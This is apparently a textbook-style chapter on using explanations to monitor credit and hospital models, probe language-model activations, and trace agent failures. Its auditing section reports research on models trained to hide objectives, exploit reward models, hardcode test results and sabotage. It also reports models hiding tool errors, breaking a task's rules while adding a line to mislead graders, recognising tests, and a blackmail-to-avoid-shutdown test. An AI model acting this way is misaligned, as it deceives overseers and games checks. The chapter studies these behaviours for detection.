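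Moshkovitz and colleagues want all explanation research to work more like this. Under their checklist, a paper should have a precise objective, claims that an experiment could refute, and an evaluation with the intended users. They also want researchers to confirm, before relying on an automatic measure of explanation quality, that it predicts how well people do the task. They consider the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. They reply that rising accuracy was a clear signal of progress in deep learning, and that explanation research lacks one. Detection and false-alarm rates for named faults could provide such a signal.

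The follow-up test misses the 20 faulty models that the method never flagged. To find those, the company would have to test every model, including those whose explanations look fine, on data from other places and on the groups of cases where the model performs worst.

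## Using explanations to monitor a system in operation

A model that passes every test before release can still fail later because the data or the world changes, which is called drift. At the bank, an update might cause the payslip software to start dropping zeros, or a new branch might bring in applicants unlike the earlier ones. In both cases the model's inputs change. Rents might also rise, making it harder for someone on 4,200 a month to repay. The applications would look the same, but their relationship to repayment would have changed, which is called *concept shift*.

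The bank can't rely on a fall in accuracy as an early warning, because it can't measure accuracy until it knows who repaid. In the home-credit data that Chen, Lundberg and Lee used for their simulated bank, the recorded outcome is whether the applicant repaid within two years, so full results for today's decisions would take two years to arrive. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Since a misread income of 420 usually leads to a refusal, the bank has no outcomes for the applicants most affected by the fault.

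An engineer can get an earlier or more specific warning by monitoring the model's inputs, which requires only the incoming data, or the attributions of its predictions, which also requires running the model. Once true outcomes arrive, the engineer can also attribute the model's errors to its inputs.

### Changes in inputs and predictions

The simplest check compares recent applications with those from a period when the system worked. A common version is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Applied to income, it calculates the share of applicants in each period who earn a given amount or less, then finds the largest gap between the two shares across all amounts. The same test works on the predicted risks.

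Suppose the payslip software drops a zero from 5 in every 100 payslips. The average income falls by only 4.5%, and the largest gap between the cumulative income distributions for the two periods is about 5 percentage points. With 500 applications in each period, a test set to give one false alarm in 20 raises an alarm only when the gap reaches about 8.6 points, so it would probably miss the fault. If hardly any applicants really earn under 1,000 a month, simply counting incomes below that level would work better, because the count would jump from almost none to about 25.

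Checking inputs one at a time can miss a change in how they relate to each other, and it raises alarms about inputs that the model doesn't use. One way to detect changed relationships is to compress all the inputs into a few numbers and try to reconstruct the originals from them. The reconstruction gets worse when those relationships change. *FMMO* (2026) uses a check of this kind alongside attributions.

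### Changes in attributions

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose comparing the attributions of old and new predictions. They call a statistical difference between the two an *explanation shift*. Their detector works in these steps:

1. Calculate the attributions for cases from the training period that the model did not learn from, and for the new cases.
2. Train a second, simple model to tell from a case's attributions whether it is old or new.
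3. Measure the second model's AUC, which here is the chance that it rates a random new case as more likely to be new than a random old one. A value near 0.5 is no better than guessing and means no alarm.
4. If the value is clearly higher, read the second model's weights to see which inputs' attributions have changed.

An input that the model ignores should receive an attribution of zero, so a change in that input should raise no alarm. However, some methods fill in missing inputs in a way that can give credit to an input the model doesn't use, such as a job title. Any change in the distribution of predictions also changes the distribution of attributions, because the attributions for each prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and a fixed average. Monitoring attributions can therefore detect any change that monitoring predictions could.

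The distribution of a model's attributions can change even when the distribution of its predictions does not. Mougan and colleagues describe a model that adds two inputs. If the inputs swap their usual ranges, the attributions for each input change, but the predictions have the same distribution as before.

In their first experiment, a model had learned to predict the product of two inputs. The correlation between the inputs then rose from 0 to 0.2, while each input's own distribution stayed the same. With 50,000 cases each from before and after the change, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the inputs detected no difference (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

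That result is less impressive than it looks, because an engineer who watched both inputs and predictions would have caught both changes without any attributions. In one example, the average product of the two inputs rises from 0 to 0.2, so the average prediction should rise by about as much, and a check on predictions would easily detect this in 50,000 cases. In the example with exchanged ranges, a check on the inputs would detect the change. Mougan and colleagues partly answer this objection by warning that tests on many inputs jointly tend to raise false alarms, which matters more for a model with hundreds of inputs than for one with two.

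The most direct recent evidence for attribution-based alarms is a doctoral thesis by the same first author, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025). It reports that explanation shift was a more sensitive indicator of changes in model behaviour than methods based on shifts in the data, on both synthetic and real datasets. But sensitivity measures only the detection rate, and an alarm that reacts to more changes is an improvement only if enough of those changes turn out to be faults.

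*FMMO* treats attributions and input checks as complementary. It pairs TreeSHAP with the reconstruction check and also fits a simpler model that approximates the full one, because explanations of single predictions may miss relationships that hold across the population. This evidence supports adding attributions to the simpler checks, particularly where a model has too many inputs for anyone to investigate every change, but it is too limited to justify dropping those checks.

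The thesis also uses the detector to assess fairness by comparing social groups instead of time periods. If the second model can predict a person's group from the attributions, the first model treats the groups differently.

None of these checks can detect the effect of rising rents. If the applications look the same and the model hasn't changed, the predictions and attributions stay the same, however many borrowers default. Mougan and colleagues cite theorems showing that no method can, in general, predict how much a model has degraded without knowing the true outcomes, and they acknowledge that their method does not overcome this limit.

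### Attributing the loss

When outcomes do arrive, the engineer can attribute the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong each prediction was. For yes-or-no outcomes, a standard definition is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln(\text{probability the model gave to what actually happened})$$

Suppose the bank had lent to the refused applicant anyway. The predicted risk was 4% for the reference applicant and 21% for the refused applicant, and income accounted for 12 of the 17 points of difference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee treat the loss as the last step in the chain, so income receives 12/17 of the change in loss and the credit score receives 5/17.

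| Outcome | Loss at 4% | Loss at 21% | Income's share | Credit score's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant repays | 0.04 | 0.24 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Applicant defaults | 3.22 | 1.56 | −1.17 | −0.49 |

A positive share means that the input made the prediction worse. The misread income raised the predicted risk of default, so its share is positive if the applicant repays and negative if the applicant defaults. Averaged over many borrowers like this one, the two effects would cancel out if about one in ten defaulted, so the engineer should look at repaid and defaulted loans separately.

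### Kilograms recorded as pounds

The same effect hid part of a planted fault in an experiment by Chen, Lundberg and Lee. They trained a tree-based model to predict deaths from American health survey data for 1999 to 2008 and tested it on data for 2009 to 2014. To imitate a broken data feed, they converted weights from kilograms to pounds for 2011 onwards, so a person weighing 80 kilograms appeared as 176.

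The fault barely affected overall performance. The model's AUC, here the chance that it ranked someone who died as higher risk than someone who survived, was 0.868 with the correct weights and 0.860 with the wrong ones.

The attributions of predictions were not much clearer. The points for the affected years were skewed but followed the same general shape as in the training data, because the model treated a person recorded as 176 like someone who really weighed that much. The researchers could see the difference on a chart that coloured each survey period separately, but they thought it might be hard to identify without the colours.

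Loss attributions revealed the fault among people who had died (the positive labels). The model had learned to associate higher weight with lower risk, so the inflated weights lowered these people's predicted risk, and many had unusually large loss attributions for weight. The inflated weights also lowered the predicted risk for survivors (the negative labels), but this moved their predictions closer to the true outcome, so the loss attributions did not clearly show the fault.

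The experiment demonstrates well how loss attributions work, but it doesn't establish that anyone needs them to find this fault. A pound is less than half a kilogram, so the average recorded weight would more than double, and the simplest check on inputs would detect the change.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee also found a problem they had not introduced themselves. Blood lead had much higher loss shares in the later surveys than in the training data, although its attributions for predictions looked similar in both. They took the ten people with the largest loss shares for blood lead in each set and replaced their blood lead values with an average. This changed the loss more in the later surveys, which suggests that blood lead partly explains why the model did worse there. However, the test used only ten extreme cases from each set, and it does not distinguish a change in people's exposure to lead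 from a change in how the survey measured it.

### Three faults in hospital data

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), in which Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP, contains better evidence, because two of the three faults it describes were real. The researchers trained a model on one year of records to predict how long hospital procedures would take, then ran it on the next three years of records as if it were in use. They plotted each input's share of the loss over time.

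The planted fault swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the three years. It was not visible in the model's overall loss, but it was visible in the chart for room 6. Overall loss combines the effects of every input, so ordinary variation in the others can hide a fault in one. A check on inputs could also miss the swap if the two rooms are about equally busy, because the number of procedures in each would hardly change.

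The first real fault showed up as a spike in the loss share for general anaesthesia soon after the simulated deployment began. The researchers traced the spike to a previously unnoticed, temporary configuration problem in the electronic medical records that affected only some procedures.

The second real problem was that atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, gradually became less useful as an input. At first, knowing that a patient had it improved the predictions, but eventually it made them worse. The researchers found that new technology and staffing changes had altered how long ablation, a treatment for the condition, took. Even a correctly recorded diagnosis could make the predictions worse, because it now went with a different duration. This was concept shift, so checks on inputs, predictions or their attributions could not have been relied on to find it, which makes it the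 strongest case here for attributing the loss.

The study was a replay of old records, and three chosen examples can't provide a false-alarm rate. The hospital also learns the duration of every procedure as soon as it ends, an advantage the bank lacks.

### Setting the threshold

An engineer can set an alarm's threshold by calculating the signal for many past weeks in which the system worked and choosing a level that the signal rarely exceeded. For the explanation shift detector, the engineer can also shuffle the "old" and "new" labels many times, retraining the second model each time, to see how far its AUC differs from 0.5 by chance.

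Even a strict threshold produces many false alarms if there are enough charts. Suppose the engineer checks 20 inputs a day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The engineer would then get about 73 false alarms a year and, if the checks are independent, at least one on 18% of days. Requiring the signal to persist for several days removes many of these but delays real warnings.

Large samples cause a different problem. With 50,000 applications in each period, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a gap of only 0.9 points to raise an alarm, rather than the earlier 8.6, so it would flag differences too small to affect anyone's loan. The engineer should therefore also set a minimum change for raising an alarm, preferably in terms of its effect on decisions.

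Some false alarms come from real but harmless changes. Incomes may rise every December when employers pay bonuses, so December is best compared with the previous December. Retraining the model or choosing a new baseline can change the attributions even if the applicants are the same, so the engineer has to recalculate the old cases' attributions before comparing them with new ones. Any new baseline should again come from files that someone has checked by hand.

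### From an alarm to its cause

An alarm identifies an input and a date. The engineer can then group the cases by source, such as the payslip layout, the branch or the operating room, and ask what changed around that date. The timing is only a clue to the cause, because a software update and a sudden economic crisis can both produce a jump.

| Origin | What the engineer may see | How to check | Response |
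|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed, such as lost zeros or swapped room labels | A sudden change, often limited to one source or format | Compare the input with the original record | Repair the feed and rerun the affected cases |
| Changed workflow, such as a faster ablation procedure | Correct inputs, but a growing share of the loss for one of them | Ask the staff what changed, and compare outcomes before and after | Retrain on recent cases, or add an input that records the change |
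| Changed population, such as applicants at a new branch | Correct inputs with a new mix of values | Measure accuracy within the new group when outcomes arrive | Retrain if accuracy has fallen; otherwise update the reference period |

*DriftGuard* (2026), a system for monitoring supply-chain forecasts, uses changes in SHAP values to look for the causes of drift. According to the paper, these changes identify causes and guide repairs more effectively than forecast errors alone. That is plausible, but forecast errors alone are a weak baseline because they don't indicate which input to investigate.

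*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) sets a more demanding test. If a method attributes a fall in performance to an input, shifting that input back should restore performance to a matching degree. The paper scores methods by how closely the effects they attribute to inputs correlate with the actual changes in performance, and uses monitoring of attribution changes as a baseline. The reasoning is the same as in component replacement. At the bank, the engineer could have someone retype the incomes from a sample of recent payslips and rerun the model. If the income shares return to normal, the fault is in the feed. If the retyped incomes match the recorded ones, the applicants or their circumstances have changed.

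This check should come before any retraining, which some teams set to run automatically when an alarm sounds. Some applicants with misread incomes will have received loans anyway because the rest of their file was strong, and most will repay because they actually earn 4,200 a month. A model retrained on those records could learn that an income of 420 is fairly safe. The alarm would stop, and the bank would start lending to people who really earn 420.

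## Looking inside a language model for the cause of a behaviour

The models in the earlier examples mostly returned a single number or label. A language model can receive thousands of words and write hundreds more. Its developers often have questions that a list of influential inputs doesn't answer, such as why the model replied in Russian to an English message.

Feature attribution rarely answers such a question. Each answer token needs a separate score for every prompt token, so a 300-token answer to a 3,000-token prompt requires 900,000 scores. Individual words also tend to matter less in a long prompt, because other words often carry the same information.

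*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched language although the prompt was entirely in English. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. An attribution might well have given "vodka" a large share of the influence on that answer, but when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Even a correct list of influential words would not have explained why training had led the model to react to them this way. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) criticises attribution more generally for giving little insight into a model's internal mechanisms.

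### Reading and changing activations

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called an *activation*. In Gemma-2-9b, a mid-sized open model, the list has 3,584 numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads one property from an activation. To build a probe that detects angry customers, an engineer collects messages from angry and calm customers, records the activations at one layer, and fits a weighted sum of the numbers in them that separates the two groups. Running the probe on each new message then takes little compute. But it detects only the property the engineer thought to look for, and training it requires labelled examples, as did training the classifier that recognised planted cues from heat maps.

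A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a question in advance. It rewrites each activation as a combination of many *features*, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the activation, which is 3,584 numbers in Gemma, and *f* is the longer list of features, for example 16,384 of them. ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second equation rebuilds the activation from the features as *x̂*. Training makes *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping most features at zero. Typically fewer than 1% of the features are active for any input.

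Researchers then have to find out what each feature responds to and label it. A feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" might be labelled "mathematics", and one that is active on "freind" and "recieve" might be labelled "spelling mistakes". When there are tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model write the labels.

Probes and autoencoders show that an activation contains some information, but the model may not use it. To find out, the engineer changes the activation and observes the output:

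1. Choose a direction in the list of numbers, such as the direction of one autoencoder feature, or the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts.
2. Add a multiple of that direction to the activation, or remove the direction from it.
3. Let the model continue, and compare the new answer with the original one.
4. Repeat with a random direction of the same size as a control, as in the X-ray experiments.

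Two tools from 2026 produce words directly. The *natural language autoencoder* of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses two copies of the language model. One copy turns an activation into a short written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}$$

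A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this training rewards a description for being true, so the researchers tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model wrote. They asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference between the two to the original activation. With a large enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

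*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens. For each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how much an activation raises the model's chance of producing it, immediately or later in the text. It averages these effects over a thousand prompts and returns a ranked list of words, which can include some that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

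### A hidden objective and four teams

Researchers can test these tools on a fault that was planted deliberately, because the right answer is then known. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) had one group plant an objective in a language model and asked other teams, who didn't know what it was, to find it.

The objective concerned *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. The language model learns to write answers that score highly, even when the high score is a mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one version of the target, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in two stages. The first stage trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous,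 such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. An auditor therefore had to find the common cause of many seemingly unrelated behaviours.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that skilled people can find a concealed objective, but four results are too few to separate the effect of one tool from the skill of the people using it. A team also cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

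Later researchers therefore gave the task to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to success. Anthropic developed the agents on this same task, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

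Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents in the 2025 work succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own training data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. So the autoencoder may have served largely as an indirect way to search the training data.

To separate the two, they repeated the audit with different sets of tools and trained both kinds of autoencoder only on general text. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. Whichever tools the agents had, sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the oddities.

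Searching the training data worked well too. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder gave these agents no further help. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from the later stage and looked mainly there. Where the written descriptions helped, they helped agents connect an oddity that questioning had already revealed with its cause. They didn't significantly increase the number of oddities found.

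This is encouraging for an auditor who has the model but not its training data. However, the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature, and descriptions from a later layer didn't mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules gave such evidence too little.

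### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A tool that finds one planted objective may fail on others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and faking solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. They taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The weaker method gave a model evasive answers to copy, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. They report that models trained on documents admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger method.

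An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every run, it could chat with the model, and it made ten guesses at the end. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper model writes varied openings of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper model prompts the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
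| Helper model supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated testing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The best three tools don't read activations. One of them exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the model had to write a user's message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

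Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in individual cases. For one version of a model that argued against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with autoencoder features about regulation and government, and 15 of 16 with each of two tools that use a helper model.

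Agents can fail to diagnose a fault even when they have useful evidence. For a model that hardcoded test results, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. By contrast, making the target more "honest" often led it to confess to faults it didn't have.

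These figures don't measure false alarms, because every target had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Five models are too few to estimate the rate of detection or of false alarms, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

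Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that develops over ordinary training might be spread more widely through it.

### Findings from audits before release

AI companies usually publish a *system card* with a new model, describing the tests they ran before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeat several findings from Anthropic's audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic built the models and the tools and made the findings, so all of this evidence is self-reported.

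The most complete diagnosis is of the Russian answer. The descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian and a user who was not a native English speaker even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The researchers examined five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. In each, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

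The cues in the prompts seemed too weak to justify this, so the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's "real" language from slight hints. They searched the training data for such examples and found them.

The researchers used the descriptions to decide where to look, and found confirmation in the training data. A stronger test would be to correct those examples, retrain the model and see whether the switching stops. A simpler tool might also have found the fault, since software can easily list training examples whose prompt and answer are in different languages. But someone would first have had to think of that check, and the researchers had a reason to because of the descriptions.

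In another audit case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that figure, rather than planning to deceive. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers checked this explanation by tracing how autoencoder features had influenced the answer. A feature for "ends in 91", active since the question, had outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" activated by the tool's result.

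In a deployed system, this behaviour is worse than it looks because the user gets the right answer and nobody learns that the tool is broken.

In the Mythos Preview finding, a programming task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions mentioned someone grading the work and characterised the line as a way to mislead them. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

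The Jacobian lens has given similar results on models with known faults. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens returned "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one trained to write malicious code. The lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during a model's safety test. When the researchers removed these from the activations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well before. A good test result may therefore depend partly on the model recognising the test.

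### Wrong labels and invented details

Researchers who rely on these tools need to know how often the labels and descriptions are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading. A substantial share were false, and further training didn't reduce that share. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they have no equivalent record of the model's internal state, so they can't say how often claims about its intentions are false.

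Generating the descriptions also takes a lot of compute. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so covering every token becomes impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens, and conversations in real audits are often longer than that.

Sparse autoencoders can produce features that have no clear meaning. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts each judge the automatic labels of around a hundred Gemma-2-9b features by hand, then used a classifier to extend those judgements to the rest of the 16,384 features. By this estimate, only 45% to 51% of the features had labels that matched what activated them. Most of the others responded to passages with no clear pattern in common, a fault in the autoencoder that a better labelling model wouldn't have fixed.

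An expert found problems with some features only by comparing them with neighbouring features. One feature seemed to respond to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but it did not respond to "state", which had a separate feature. An engineer who monitored only the first feature would have missed some of the words it appeared to cover.

Researchers often use automatic scores to decide which labels to trust. When Kim and colleagues used such scores alone, 58% of the features with no clear pattern passed as well explained. Their percentages are rough, however. They compared the results with labels that one of the researchers had separately given to 233 features. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, each expert's full set of results scored about 0.4, barely above the 0.36 for the automatic scores. Combining the three experts raised this to 0.62. All three agreed that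 the autoencoder caused most of the failures.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests. They didn't use sparse autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. The researchers later tried existing autoencoders on the same models, knowing which ones were doing badly on purpose, but couldn't agree on whether the autoencoders would have helped the auditors.

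Sparse autoencoders nevertheless leave less room for invented details than a language model's written descriptions, because they perform a simple calculation on the activation. This makes them useful for checking a specific hypothesis, as with 491 and 492. If the engineer already knows what to look for, a probe may be enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that probes might also detect when a model has recognised a test, which is one of the main uses they propose for their own tool.

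### The model's written reasoning

A language model's chain of thought is much easier to read than an activation. Recent evidence suggests that it often leaves out something that affected the answer, although it can look like a complete explanation.

The clearest example uses no interpretability tool. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, it always gave one. When they added to its instructions a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Only the instructions had changed, so the reward must have affected the answer. But the result depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

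Written reasoning can also contradict the answer. Opus 4.6 sometimes kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, while its written calculations repeatedly produced the correct one, 24. A developer reading the calculations would see that something was wrong but not why the model kept writing 48.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where a model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so, across 16 tests of safety and ability. They took 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and checked whether any of the descriptions indicated that it had recognised the test. In 10 of the 16 tests, at least one description did so for more than 5% of responses, and in 7 of those 10 the model's text never mentioned being tested. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming conversations, and both were about designing tests.

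The result was the opposite in a test of whether a model will blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The written text revealed more often than the descriptions did that the model had recognised the test. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the short passage where the model mentioned being tested. Reading the reasoning is therefore still worthwhile, and a suspicious statement in it deserves a follow-up. But the developer shouldn't rule out a cause because the reasoning doesn't mention it. Changing the suspected part of the prompt and rerunning the model is a better test.

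### Faults that activations can't show

Suppose the bank adds a language model that writes its refusal letters. For the refused applicant, the model receives the misread income of 420 and gives low income as the reason. A probe for low income would detect it, and a sparse autoencoder would probably show features for low pay and debt. If the engineer changed the activations to represent a higher income, the letter would change. All these results could be correct without helping the engineer trace the error to the payslip software.

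If the bank instead used a language model to read the payslips, and the model received "4,200" but output "420", the error would have occurred inside the model. The model's activations might then show where.

Faults can also occur after the model finishes its calculation. When the software on Anthropic's servers dropped the most likely token, the activations could have been normal even though the user received the wrong word. An engineer who replayed the request on a working server to record the activations would have seen nothing wrong. Activations also can't show that the reviewer signed without reading the file, or that the bank never built a check on incomes.

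They may still contain a hint of a fault elsewhere. The Jacobian lens showed that a model had represented some search results as a *prompt injection*, text planted to give it unauthorised instructions. In the case of the rigged calculation tool, the descriptions indicated that something was incorrect. The model that writes the bank's letters might likewise represent 420 as an implausible monthly income for a loan applicant. The engineer would then have good reason to check the figure, and would need the payslip to do so.

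## Finding where an AI agent went wrong from its execution trace

An *AI agent* is a program that carries out a task by running a language model repeatedly. At each step the model chooses an action, such as searching the web, reading a file or running a calculation. The program performs the action and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Some systems have several agents that do different jobs and send each other messages. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "agentic system" for these multi-agent systems, while other writers also use it for a single agent.

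A model that scores loan applications can be written as *y = f(x)*, and an explanation of it accounts for one output from one input. An agent's run is longer. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write it as a *trajectory*:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, o_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t, o_t, \ldots, s_T)$$

Here *s* is the agent's state at step *t* (its plan and what it has gathered so far), *a* is the action it takes, and *o* is the observation that comes back. The run succeeds or fails as a whole. An action can be sensible given the agent's state even if that state is wrong because of something that happened ten steps earlier. An engineer therefore has to explain the sequence, using the *execution trace*, the ordered record of the agent's steps, tool calls, observations and messages.

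### A refusal in eight steps

Suppose the bank keeps its risk model but hands the rest of the work to a team of agents. The trace for the refused applicant might look like this:

| Step | Agent | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the applicant's monthly income | Request delivered |
| 2 | Document agent | Opens the payslip | Text that includes "4,200" |
| 3 | Document agent | Enters an income of 420 in the shared file | File saved |
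| 4 | Risk agent | Requests the outside credit score | Score returned |
| 5 | Risk agent | Runs the bank's model on the file | Risk of 21% |
| 6 | Checking agent | Approves the file without opening the payslip | File marked as checked |
| 7 | Decision agent | Applies the 10% rule | Refusal recorded |
| 8 | Letter agent | Writes that an income of 420 is too low | Letter sent |

The applicant sees the error in the letter, but the letter agent copied the file correctly. The risk agent and the decision agent also acted correctly on the figure they had. The zero was lost at step 3, five steps before anyone outside the bank could notice.

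*Failure attribution* means naming the agent and the step that caused a task to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give the definition that most later work starts from. Let *Z(τ)* be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake by agent *i* at step *t*, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones adjust. Call the new run *τ*<sup>(i,t)</sup>. The mistake is *decisive* if

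$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest one counts as the point where the agent went wrong. Checking whether a mistake is decisive means applying component replacement to a single action. At the bank, entering 4,200 at step 3 lowers the predicted risk to 7%, and the applicant gets the loan.

### Whether explanations of the parts add up

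Zhu and colleagues argue that explaining each component separately won't explain the system, for three reasons. First, the explanations can't be compared, because a heat map marks pixels, attention weights mark words, and a log lists actions. Second, an error can spread slowly, so that a misperception at one step limits the reasoning two steps later, affects the choice of tool two steps after that, and makes the run fail only at the seventh step. Third, a system that serves many users at once produces thousands of explanations from overlapping runs. They conclude that some failures are *emergent*, meaning that the explanations of the components together don't account for them.

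They add that Shapley values can't divide credit among an agent's components, because the system won't run with most of them missing and because their effects multiply instead of adding. But the engineer can correct components instead of removing them, as in the bank's replay of 100 applications, and then every combination runs. Shapley values also don't require effects to add. If two corrections fix the run only when made together, each gets half the credit.

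The broader argument is about half right. A correct explanation of step 5 attributes 12 of the 17 points of extra risk to the income, and no number of such explanations would reveal that the income was false. But an engineer can explain the failure entirely from the components and what passed between them, by comparing the observation from step 2 with the action in step 3. The same is true of failures that look more emergent. Suppose two agents, each following its instructions, wait for each other to reply. Neither looks faulty alone, but their instructions and the message log together explain why nothing happens.

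The missing part is therefore the connections between components. Zhu and colleagues report no experiment, and they describe no failure that a record of those connections couldn't explain. Their practical advice doesn't depend on emergence. They want developers to judge explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, and to test methods on systems with deliberately introduced faults. They also point out that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate states and messages between agents, and nobody can reconstruct the connections without those logs.

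### Which kinds of mistake go with failure

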